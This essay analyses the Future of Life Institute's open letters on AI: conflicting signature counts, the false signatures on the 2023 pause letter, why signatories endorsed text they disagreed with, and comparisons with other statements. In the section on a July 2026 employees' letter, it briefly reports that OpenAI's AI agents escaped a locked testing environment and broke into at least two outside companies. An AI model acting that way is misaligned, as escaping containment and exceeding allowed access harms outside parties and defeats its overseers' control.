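| Autonomous-weapons letter | 28 July 2015 | over 1,000 researchers, nearly 1,000 others | Organisers' press release |
| | 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 researchers, over 11,000 others | Tegmark |
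| | 2015, day unknown | 2,274 researchers, 12,904 others | Portside |
| | 2015, day unknown | 2,981 researchers, 17,190 others | Stop Killer Robots |
| | May 2026 | 34,378 in all | Future of Life Institute |
| Asilomar Principles | 31 January 2017 | over 1,500 | CSER |
| | May 2026 | 5,720 | Future of Life Institute |
| Pause letter | 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Fortune |
| | 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
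| | About the same week | more than 30,000 | Vice |
| | About May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| | February 2026 | 33,705 | Longterm Wiki |
| | August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) |

The older totals grew mostly because FLI kept collecting signatures, but it didn't always keep its pages consistent. The January letter's counter shows 11,251, while a sentence further down the same page still puts the number of signatories at "over 8,000".

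Early counts of signatures on the pause letter differ widely, and a notice from FLI explains most of the gap. Within days of the release, FLI announced above the list that it was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones until its checks caught up. Reuters' figure of 1,800 is therefore probably the number displayed, and Vice's 30,000 the number collected. The Future of Life Institute FAQs, dated 31 March, support this reading, since they claim over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, well above Reuters' total unless a great many people were both. However, FLI kept updating that page, so it may have added the claim after 31 March.

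Struckman and Kupiec don't say where they got the figure of 50,000, and no other source explains it. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, published some months after the letter's release, still gave "more than 30,000". The form may have received 50,000 entries, of which about 32,000 passed the checks. In that case, more than a third would have been duplicates, jokes or entries from people who never confirmed their email address. That share seems high but not absurd for a letter with this much publicity.

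The smaller difference, between 33,705 and 31,810, is also unexplained. FLI may have removed names, or its pages may use different counts.

### What a total leaves out

A large number of signatures shows that many people were willing to put their names to a demand in public, but not what share of any group agreed with it, because an open letter doesn't record how many people disagree.

This matters most for the invited experts, whose names are the most persuasive. FLI approached hundreds of people before it released the pause letter and has not said how many declined or didn't answer. If 300 experts had signed, the published list would look the same whether FLI had asked 400 and three-quarters signed, or had asked 3,000 and nine out of ten declined or didn't answer.

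A total also doesn't separate researchers from other signatories. When Russell and Walsh announced the weapons letter, slightly more than half of the signatories were researchers. A day later, signatures through the public form had lowered that share to about 13 percent, and in the two later counts from 2015 it was about 15 percent. An article that cited "20,000 signatures" as the opinion of AI experts would have been wrong about roughly 17,000 of them. Careful readers could see this because the organisers listed researchers and others separately. FLI's page for the Asilomar Principles makes the same split, with 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The totals for the January 2015 letter and the pause letter have no such breakdown.

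Some people signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with much of it. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 replies, including 21 interviews. Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the January 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". One signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

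They signed anyway because they wanted developers to slow down, or wanted regulators and the public to pay attention. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist in Johannesburg, said that one weighs up a document like this, and that on average it matched his beliefs. The sample is tiny, and people with an unusual reason for signing may have been keener to talk about it, so it isn't good evidence of how common such reservations were. But these were early signatories, several of them senior, and their names gave the letter its authority.

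The later totals are even harder to interpret because collection was open-ended. The pause letter's page still had a working form in August 2026, almost three years after a six-month pause that began in March 2023 would have ended. Several companies had long since trained systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it isn't clear what someone who signed in 2026 was asking for.

The weapons letter has more signatures than the pause letter, but it has been collecting them for nearly eight years longer, so the totals are a poor way to rank the two. Counts at a similar age are more informative. The weapons letter had about 13,000 signatures a day after its announcement, and the pause letter had over 30,000 within roughly a week. The pause letter may therefore have spread faster, though the weapons letter had already shown that an FLI web form could collect more than ten thousand names in about a day.

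### The false signatures of March 2023

FLI sent out the pause letter under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media before the embargo ended, when the signature form was already accepting names. FLI later wrote that some people were "incorrectly and maliciously added to the list" before it was ready to publish the letter widely.

Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* gives the fullest account of what followed. Before the embargo ended, the names of Bill Gates and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, were at the top of the list. Altman's was especially startling because he appeared to be asking his own company to stop training its next model. Gorrell emailed FLI, and Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as it heard about them.

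The tighter process did not keep out false signatures. Altman's name appeared again, at the top of the list, after the embargo ended and the letter had spread on Twitter. The rapper Ja Rule's name apparently appeared there next. Vice reported two more false entries, for the Chinese president Xi Jinping and LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta.

Xi's name was an obvious joke, but LeCun's did more harm because it was believable. He had signed both of FLI's 2015 letters, so readers who knew them had good reason to think he had signed this one too. He opposed it and had to say so on Twitter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

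FLI then stopped displaying new signatures. It said in a notice that it had "independently and directly verified" the names near the top of the list. Vice's article applies a similar assurance to *all* the signatories, which can't be right if there were more than 30,000 of them. FLI was probably referring to the notable names that Vice had just listed, and in its FAQs it vouches only for the top of the list.

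By then reporters were checking signatures themselves. A Reuters journalist confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI, had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune (2023) wrote on 30 March that nobody from OpenAI had signed, but added that FLI was still vetting new names. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they were shocked by some of the names, and one reaction was that they "didn't trust any of it". For a few days, this distrust made even the genuine signatures of Bengio and Russell less credible.

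The Guardian, as summarised by Asia Business Daily, blamed insufficient identity checks before the release, which fits the order of events better than FLI's explanation, the early leak. The leak accounts for the first false names, but Altman's name reappeared and Ja Rule's appeared after FLI knew about the problem. Pranksters could succeed only because names were displayed before anyone had properly checked them.

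### Whether the older checks would have helped

The checks that FLI describes on its 2015 lists would have stopped some of the false signatures in 2023. Email verification is the weakest of these checks because it proves only that the signer controls the address they entered, and anyone can open an email account in Altman's name. A human reviewer would have spotted Xi's signature immediately and would surely have questioned Gates's. But a reviewer who remembered that LeCun had signed in 2015 might have accepted the signature in his name, and only a message to LeCun himself would have confirmed whether it was real.

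So before displaying a name, FLI needed to have somebody read it and, if the person was famous, contact them. This isn't difficult, but the list grows slowly while reporters are watching it, and people who have signed complain that they can't find their names. FLI accepted these drawbacks after the false names were in the news.

FLI could have seen the need for stricter checks earlier. The rush of signatures in July 2015 had shown how quickly names could arrive, and the pause letter was always likely to attract more attention and more hostility. But nobody seems to have tried very hard to spoil the 2015 lists, and hardly anyone had a reason to spoil the January one. If FLI's checks on the public form were loose in those years, it had little chance to notice.

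The pause letter's page now has a "Signature corrections" section, with an address for anyone who believes their signature is there in error. Someone well known will hear about a false signature within hours, as LeCun did, but an obscure professor may never think to check the list.

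## How the March 2023 pause letter was put together

According to FLI's FAQs, its staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The letter was in the news fifteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, so FLI either wrote it and gathered its first signatures in about two weeks or began before the release.

### From 14 to 29 March

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. FLI's page dates the letter's publication to 22 March, and FLI has marked its anniversaries on that date. But FLI first circulated the letter under embargo, and the press coverage came a week later. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported on it at 6:34 a.m. New York time on 29 March. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, says he signed on 29 March.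 Bengio had advised on the text, so he had probably agreed to sign earlier. FLI most likely had the page ready for invited signatories on 22 March and released the letter to everyone on 28 or 29 March.

The letter's notes help show when it was written. One cites an ABC News interview of 16 March in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted he was a little scared of AI. Others cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study of early experiments with the model. If those notes were in the letter from the start, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) finished it between 16 and 22 March. They may have been added later, since FLI's saved copy dates from 5 May. Still, FLI could hardly have asked laboratories to stop at GPT-4 before it knew what the model could do.

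This leaves little time for the early signatures that Struckman and Kupiec date to "weeks before" publication. Invited experts had eight days after GPT-4's release if publication means 22 March, and fifteen if it means 29 March. The two students cite no source for the statement, and they are not always careful with dates. Their reference list dates one interview to 23 March, four weeks before any of the others, which looks like a mistake for April.

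The organisers' accounts don't settle when work on the letter began. FLI's FAQs give no starting date. Tegmark came closest to giving one in September, in an interview for *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said that most experts had recently thought such a system was decades away "and then GPT-4 gave us that", and that FLI felt there was a great deal of pent-up anxiety. By his account, GPT-4 prompted the letter, but he was explaining his motives, and nobody had asked him when the drafting started.

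Some of the material is older than GPT-4, including a Time interview of 12 January in which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind urged caution. This is weak evidence that drafting began before GPT-4's release, since the interview would have been easy to find afterwards. FLI may have had an earlier draft, or at least the idea of a letter, but the text that people signed was probably written in about a week, which is fast but feasible for seven paragraphs.

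### From a principle to a pause

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. It then quotes principle 20 of the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar Principles, under which people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", because it might profoundly alter the course of life on Earth. According to the letter, this planning is not happening, even though laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control.

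The signatories then ask four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The first two concern dangers that many people already saw in chatbots, and the last two concern fears that the January 2015 letter had left out. The signatories say that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

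The signatories then use OpenAI's own words to argue for a pause. The company had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase their computing power. The signatories agree and write that "that point is now."

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asks all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers. If the laboratories can't arrange it quickly, the letter says, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Work on AI in general could continue.

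The signatories also want seven things from policymakers and developers:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods to distinguish real content from synthetic content and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical research on AI safety
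- institutions that can cope with economic and political disruption

More research, which was the whole of FLI's request in January 2015, is now the sixth item on a list.

The letter's call to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 set a limit that is weaker than it looks. Kahn noticed that the signatories did not define "powerful" or say how anyone would verify a pause. FLI replied in its FAQs that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That is reasonable, but OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, and FLI complained in its 31 March newsletter that the company had withheld details about the model. Outsiders could have chosen a threshold, but they could not have known whether it matched GPT-4.

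The second is the requirement that the protocols make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which resembles the standard of proof in a criminal trial. According to a note, there is "ample legal precedent" for this standard, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much lower standard, which a car can meet without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The OECD's principles are also not law.

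The signatories cite human cloning and changes to the human germline as precedents, technologies that society has already "hit pause" on. In its FAQs, FLI adds the biologists' halt to recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference, whose name FLI had borrowed in 2017. Those biologists had stopped their own experiments, whereas most of the 2023 signatories were asking other people to stop.

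### What FLI reused

FLI published the letter on its own website with a public form, as it had done with the earlier texts. It also went back to earlier signatories. The first five names on the list in May 2023 were Bengio, Russell, Selman, Musk and Wozniak, all of whom had signed FLI letters in 2015. FLI's five founders also signed, as did Roman Yampolskiy, who had wanted people to assume that AI would become "maximally capable".

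Selman is the most surprising signatory. In 2015 he said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He may have changed his mind, but his signature doesn't prove it, because someone worried only about propaganda and jobs could also have signed.

Other earlier supporters were missing. Hassabis and Hinton had each signed both letters in 2015. Neither is among the named signatories in 2023, though Hassabis appears in the notes as the head of a laboratory that had acknowledged the risks. LeCun opposed the letter, although somebody had added his name to it. DeepMind was now one of the companies that would have to stop work, yet three of its research scientists were named signatories, including FLI's co-founder Krakovna.

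FLI again mixed scientists with famous people, but it arranged them differently. Musk is 37th on the January 2015 list, and the organisers of the weapons letter put him in a separate group of "other endorsers". On the pause letter he is fourth, between Selman and Wozniak. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang also appear above most of the AI researchers. The top of the list gave readers a poor idea of which signatories knew how these systems worked.

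The Asilomar Principles gave FLI a text of its own that many people had already accepted, which it had lacked in 2015. The signatories could argue that laboratories were breaking a norm the field had endorsed. But principle 20 is a weak basis for a pause because it doesn't specify how much care is "commensurate". A researcher at OpenAI could accept it and still think the company was careful enough.

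FLI stretched the endorsement further in its newsletter, claiming that "over 5000 leading scientists" who had signed the Asilomar Principles shared its view that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive. None of the 23 principles sets that condition. FLI later counted fewer than 1,800 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories on its page, and the rest had signed through a form open to anyone.

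### What was new

The pause letter specified who should act and when much more precisely than the earlier texts did. It addressed "all AI labs" without listing companies, but it named one company's product as the limit and quoted that company's promises. FLI acknowledged in its FAQs that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors".

| Text | What the signatories wanted | Who would have to give something up | Deadline | If they refused |
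|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Hardly anyone | None | No provision |
| Autonomous-weapons letter | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | States and arms manufacturers | None | No provision |
| Asilomar Principles | Research and development in line with 23 principles | Nobody in particular | None | No provision |
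| Pause letter | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The few laboratories able to train them | Immediate start, for at least six months | Governments impose a moratorium |

The 2015 weapons letter demanded more than the 2017 principles, so FLI's demands did not grow steadily over time. The weapons letter also went further than the 2023 pause letter in one respect, because it called for a ban with no end date rather than a temporary halt.

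The pause letter's deadline made more difference than the size of its demand. The January 2015 letter set no date by which it could be judged a failure, and diplomats were still discussing autonomous weapons eleven years after the July letter. Because the pause letter could be judged by a set date, reporters could explain it easily and had a reason to return to the subject in September, when they could also report that no laboratory had paused.

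FLI also handled the press differently in 2023. It had kept reporters out of its January 2015 conference and then complained about the headlines. This time it prepared an embargoed press release, and its representatives held a virtual press conference with Bengio after the letter came out. It also asked its roughly 25,000 newsletter subscribers to sign and share the letter. In April it published separate policy recommendations, which gave officials more detail than the letter's single paragraph on governance.

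### Why people signed a text they disagreed with

The January 2015 letter was so general that people with opposite views of AI could agree with every sentence. That was no longer possible with the 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Struckman and Kupiec's study, though small, is the best available evidence of how early signatories dealt with this.

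Of the 37 participants, 21 gave interviews, and the others used two online forms meant for people with less time. They lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All 37 approved how the paper represented them.

Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias". They left out people who had read the letter and declined to sign, so the study can't show how experts in general regarded it. Nearly all the dated interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, so someone who had hoped for a pause in March might have been embarrassed to admit it by then.

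Within those limits, the findings are fairly consistent. Hardly anyone had expected a pause, and Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, who "disagreed with almost every line", said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with existing dangers. He worried about cognitive and economic polarisation, with people seeing "different realities", and about convincing phishing emails. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

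At the other extreme, James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, thought nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all, since even a one percent chance of wiping out humanity was too high. He considered six months far too short, while some of the others did not think a pause was the right step.

The people who had reservations signed mostly because of the effect they thought the letter would have. They had three audiences in mind:

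- **Developers.** Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". A company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, so it needs a respectable excuse.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.
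- **The public.** Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, expected the letter to have an impact because of its main signatories.

Baeza-Yates's answer shows one way a list of signatures grows. He signed because he saw Musk's and Bengio's names, concluded that people would pay attention to the letter, and wanted to be part of it, not because either of them had persuaded him that the text was right.

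The participants did agree that companies were releasing AI systems too fast and understood them too little. Winfield called it "bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, said that civil engineers don't test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. Nearly everyone worried about jobs. Others mentioned false information, people's attachment to chatbots, the treatment of low-paid workers who label data, and the power of a few companies. Hardly any of these worries depend on superintelligence.

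A signature on the pause letter is therefore harder to interpret than one from January 2015. The 2015 signatories agreed on the text even though they disagreed about the future, while many of the 2023 signatories in the study also disagreed with the text. Vardi, for example, clearly wanted governments to act, but it would be wrong to count him as an expert who wanted a six-month pause or feared extinction.

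FLI's copy of the letter from 5 May shows 27,565 signatures. This is fewer than the 30,000 FLI had claimed on 31 March, probably because the later count includes only names that had passed FLI's checks.

### What the organisers said they wanted

In March the organisers presented the pause as a genuine demand. Tegmark told the Boston Globe, in a remark reproduced by MIT News, that "we're trying to pause development" to get AI's benefits without unnecessary harm. In its FAQs, FLI described the "central hope" as a halt during which competing companies would work out together how to proceed more safely. FLI believed that the companies would like a pause but were afraid of falling behind. The Asilomar principle on race avoidance was meant to address the same problem, which FLI now proposed to solve by having everyone stop at once.

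FLI wrote that the governance measures would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months. At the press conference, Bengio said that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere".

By September Tegmark was describing a different goal. He told Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". His "key goal" had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, since many kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". Tallinn similarly said that month that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded.

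There is some evidence that FLI had doubts in March 2023, before its demand for a pause had failed. The newsletter that asked readers to sign the letter also included an item about the physicists who urged the United States in 1945 not to use the atomic bomb on Japan. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August. FLI then asked readers how likely AI laboratories were to pause, given commercial and geopolitical pressures, and whether anyone could put the genie back into the bottle. If FLI had been confident of a pause, it would probably have chosen a more hopeful example.

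Tegmark's two accounts are compatible. He could have wanted a pause, thought it unlikely, and expected the request to start a debate either way. But the debate depended on people taking the request seriously, so he had good reason not to mention his low expectations in March.

Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited it with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). FLI said that since the letter, the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown that Americans were worried and preferred a slowdown. Tegmark also cited the Senate hearings as a sign of the letter's success.

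Those events followed the letter, but that doesn't show that the letter caused them. Politicians had other reasons to take an interest in AI in 2023, above all the spread of ChatGPT. The claim that the letter started the conversation is also too strong, because Hawking and Musk had made headlines by warning of the same risk in 2014. More plausibly, the letter made the subject easier to raise. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* similarly concluded that it had helped to normalise expressing deep fears about AI.

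FLI's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* conceded that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had only intensified. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained in FLI's anniversary statement of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Aguirre told Axios that the British government's AI safety summit, due that November, was now the best chance of slowing AI down.

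A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. He no longer looked to the laboratories to restrain themselves, and wrote that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside", an approach that had been the fallback in March 2023.

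## How much the earlier letters explain the 2023 response

FLI released the pause letter about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, with Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak at the top of the list of signatories. One explanation for the response is that FLI had organised open letters before. Unlike a new organisation, it already knew many people who had signed its letters, reporters recognised its name, and its staff had a routine for collecting and publishing signatures.

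If that explanation is right, people who signed in 2015, including the best known, should appear again in 2023, especially near the top of the list. FLI's letters on other subjects should also have drawn a fair number of signatures, since it used much the same staff and website for them. Organisations without FLI's history should have struggled to attract comparable signatories.

### Who signed again

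The version of the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 letter printed in AI Magazine names its 112 earliest signatories. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the pause letter's list from March 2023, has 1,377 entries, including some duplicates.

The *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement) is a useful comparison. The Center for AI Safety, a much younger non-profit than FLI, published it on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison uses the first 50 names on the statement.

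A 2015 signatory counts as returning if the same name appears on the pause letter with a job that person could plausibly have held in 2023. Small differences in spelling don't matter, so Viktoriya Krakovna in 2015 and Victoria Krakovna in 2023 count as the same person. János Kramár's entry on the pause letter gives no job, but his name is rare enough to accept as a match.

By this rule, 24 of the 112 are on the blog's copy, and counting Selman brings the total to 25. He is missing from that copy but was third on FLI's own list by 5 May, so either he signed late or FLI took a while to display his name.

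| The 112 earliest signatories of January 2015 | Number |
|---|---|
| Signed the pause letter only | 23 |
| Among the first 50 on the extinction statement only | 9 |
| Both (Bengio and Russell) | 2 |
| Neither | 78 |

Hawking died in 2018, which leaves at most 111 people who could have signed in 2023. About 23 percent of them signed the pause letter. Seven of the 111 belonged to FLI in 2015 (the five founders plus Kramár and Richard Mallah), and six of those seven signed. Founders have an obvious reason to sign their own organisation's letter, so explaining their signatures doesn't require a theory of repertoires. Among the other 104 people, 19 signed, or about 18 percent.

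These figures are minimums, because the list was copied while the Future of Life Institute had stopped displaying new signatures. The extinction statement has hundreds of signatories, so some of the 78 people in the bottom row probably appear further down its list. The 112 are a small part of the nearly 7,000 people who had signed the January letter by the end of 2015. Anyone who signed later that year and again in 2023 isn't counted.

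The position of the returning names matters more. Eleven of the 24 are among the first 31 entries on the blog's copy, about one entry in three. The other 13 are among the remaining 1,346, about one in a hundred. Some of this clustering would have happened anyway, because FLI put well-known people first and most people who were well known in 2015 still were in 2023. But the first four names, which most readers would have seen, were all also on the 2015 list.

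FLI had also made contacts that don't appear in the 2015 list. Five entries name Metaculus, a forecasting website that Aguirre co-founded, and four name Improve the News, a project that Tegmark started. The investor George Godula described himself as a "previous FLI donor". At least a dozen entries name Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and several of those are from students. One well-connected signatory could apparently bring in many colleagues, whether or not they had heard of FLI.

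### Who was missing in March 2023

Hinton, LeCun, Hassabis, Sutskever and Etzioni were among FLI's most impressive signatories in January 2015, but none of them is on the March copy of the pause letter's list. Of the first fifteen names on the 2015 list, only Russell, Selman and Bengio signed the pause letter.

Eight of the same fifteen people are among the first 50 names on the extinction statement: Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Horvitz and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell. The organisation behind the statement had no history of open letters, but it recruited many more of FLI's leading 2015 signatories than FLI did for the pause letter.

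Their employers probably explain most of the difference. Nine of the 112 are among the first 50 signatories of the extinction statement but, as far as the lists show, did not sign the pause letter. In March 2023, seven of those nine worked for companies that were building large AI models or paying for them: Hinton and James Manyika at Google, Hassabis and Legg at DeepMind, Sutskever at OpenAI, Horvitz at Microsoft, and Suleyman at his new company, Inflection AI. FLI was asking most of these companies to stop work immediately, whereas the Center asked for no particular action.

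Hinton's case fits this explanation well. His 2015 entry lists both the University of Toronto and Google. He left Google in early May 2023, and at the end of that month he was free to sign the extinction statement as an emeritus professor at Toronto.

The explanation doesn't fit everyone. Krakovna signed the pause letter while working at DeepMind, although she had an obvious reason to support FLI. LeCun publicly disagreed with the pause letter, and The Decoder noted that he and his employer, Meta, were also missing from the extinction statement. Etzioni is on neither list, though the institute he had led was not racing to build a successor to GPT-4.

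FLI had known Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for eight years. All three had helped plan its first conference, and Hassabis had spoken at its second. They still did not sign the 2023 letter, which would have meant asking their own companies to stop. FLI's contacts helped most in getting signatures from professors and from people such as Musk, who did not then run a laboratory that would have had to pause.

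### What the extinction statement can show

Only seven of the Center's first 50 signatories are on the March copy of the pause letter's list: Bengio, Russell, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto, Gillian Hadfield, Pattie Maes, Joseph Sifakis and Emad Mostaque. The other 43 include Bill Gates, a member of Congress and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies FLI most wanted to stop.

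FLI's first 50 names in March include 11 of the 112 early signatories from 2015, though four of those 11 were FLI's own founders. The Center's first 50 also include 11. If FLI's past letters had given it privileged access to senior people in the field, one would expect it to have a clearer advantage over a newcomer like the Center.

The Center has edited its list since the release. It now describes two signatories as co-founders of xAI, a company Musk announced in July 2023, so the order may have changed as well. The exact figures are therefore less reliable, but only a large reordering would reverse the comparison.

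The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* doesn't describe how the Center invited so many people to sign. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact", so it must have been in touch with at least some of them directly. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, was an AI researcher himself. Bengio and Russell had also just signed FLI's pause letter, and an invitation from either of them would have helped any organiser reach other signatories.

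The wording of the Center's statement also helped. It has 22 words and no timetable, and people can agree with it while disagreeing about what to do next. FLI had taken much the same approach in its January 2015 letter, which left out everything its signatories disagreed about, but it took a riskier one in its 2023 pause letter.

The extinction statement is an imperfect test, however, because it came after the pause letter. The Center said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that it wanted to change this. Tegmark later gave a similar reason for the pause letter. If FLI had already made such concerns more respectable in March, that contributed to the Center's success in May. A chief executive who had just spent two months answering questions about the pause letter may also have welcomed a milder text to sign.

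### FLI's letters on other subjects

FLI published two other letters within a year of the pause letter. One, from October 2022, opposed nuclear escalation in the war in Ukraine. The other, published in February 2024 with The Elders, a group of former statesmen, urged world leaders to act on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. In May 2026, FLI's website showed 998 signatures for the nuclear letter and 2,672 for the joint letter. The pause letter had 31,810, about 32 times as many as the nuclear letter and 12 times as many as the joint letter.

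That comparison is fair only if all three letters were equally easy to sign, which isn't certain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still had a public form on its page for the pause letter in August 2026. For a letter on licensing AI, the website shows "Closed" instead of a signature total. It shows totals for the nuclear letter and the letter with The Elders, which suggests that the public could sign them, at least for a time. But FLI may have advertised those forms less than the pause letter's, or cared mainly about a few eminent signatories. The total for the letter with The Elders was still 2,672 in August 2026, but its form may still have been open, since the pause letter's total also stayed the same from May to August with its form open.

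Even allowing for this, the gap suggests that FLI could not collect large numbers of signatures whenever it liked. The nuclear letter came only five months before the pause letter, and FLI can't have become 30 times better at collecting signatures in that time. By February 2024 FLI was far better known than it had been a year earlier and had a famous partner, yet fewer than 3,000 people signed their joint letter.

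The subject evidently mattered, though it isn't clear from these letters exactly how. The nuclear letter concerned a different danger and appeared about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its low total could be due to either topic or timing. The letter with The Elders is more informative because AI was still in the news in February 2024. It listed AI as one of four threats and asked for leadership in general. FLI's 2025 superintelligence statement, which concerned AI alone and called for a prohibition, had 134,015 signatures by August 2026. FLI's letters seem to attract the most signatures when they make a single blunt demand about AI.

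### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

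These totals are tiny next to FLI's, but the pause letter's list includes electricians, pilots and retired teachers, hardly any of whom could have signed the employees' letter. The companies represented were the ones FLI had asked to stop in 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Meta employees also signed, although the company's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a sympathetic statement from OpenAI, which said that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress and that the company hoped to help develop the means of doing so.

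It isn't clear who organised the letter or how they found the first thousand people. Colleagues can recruit each other at work, so the organisers may not have needed a mailing list or a famous name. Nothing suggests that FLI was involved.

The timing resembles that of the pause letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The organisers may have begun before OpenAI's disclosure, since 1,134 signatures on the first day implies some preparation. But reporters had the breach in mind when the letter appeared, as they had GPT-4 in mind in March 2023.

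Sutskever, who by 2026 was running the company Safe Superintelligence, signed this letter too. He had signed FLI's letter in January 2015 and the extinction statement in 2023. But as far as the March copy shows, he did not sign the pause letter, which would have stopped his own laboratory's work at once.

| Text | Organiser | In the news at the time | Who signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
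| Nuclear escalation letter, October 2022 | FLI | War in Ukraine | Probably anyone | 998 (May 2026) |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | GPT-4 | Anyone | 31,810 (August 2026) |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Debate that followed GPT-4 and the pause letter | Experts and public figures | Hundreds (May 2023) |
| Letter with The Elders, February 2024 | FLI and The Elders | No single event | Probably anyone | 2,672 (August 2026) |
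| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Unclear | Break-ins by OpenAI's agents | Employees of AI companies | 1,324 (early August 2026) |

### Speed, and what money could buy

FLI's history mainly helps explain how quickly it responded. The pause letter came out fifteen days after GPT-4's release, and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement came out after eleven weeks. The difference isn't a direct measure of skill, because the Center may not have been reacting to GPT-4 or may have started much later. But in March 2023 FLI already had several useful resources, including an Asilomar principle to quote, a website that could accept signatures, and the email addresses of people like Russell.

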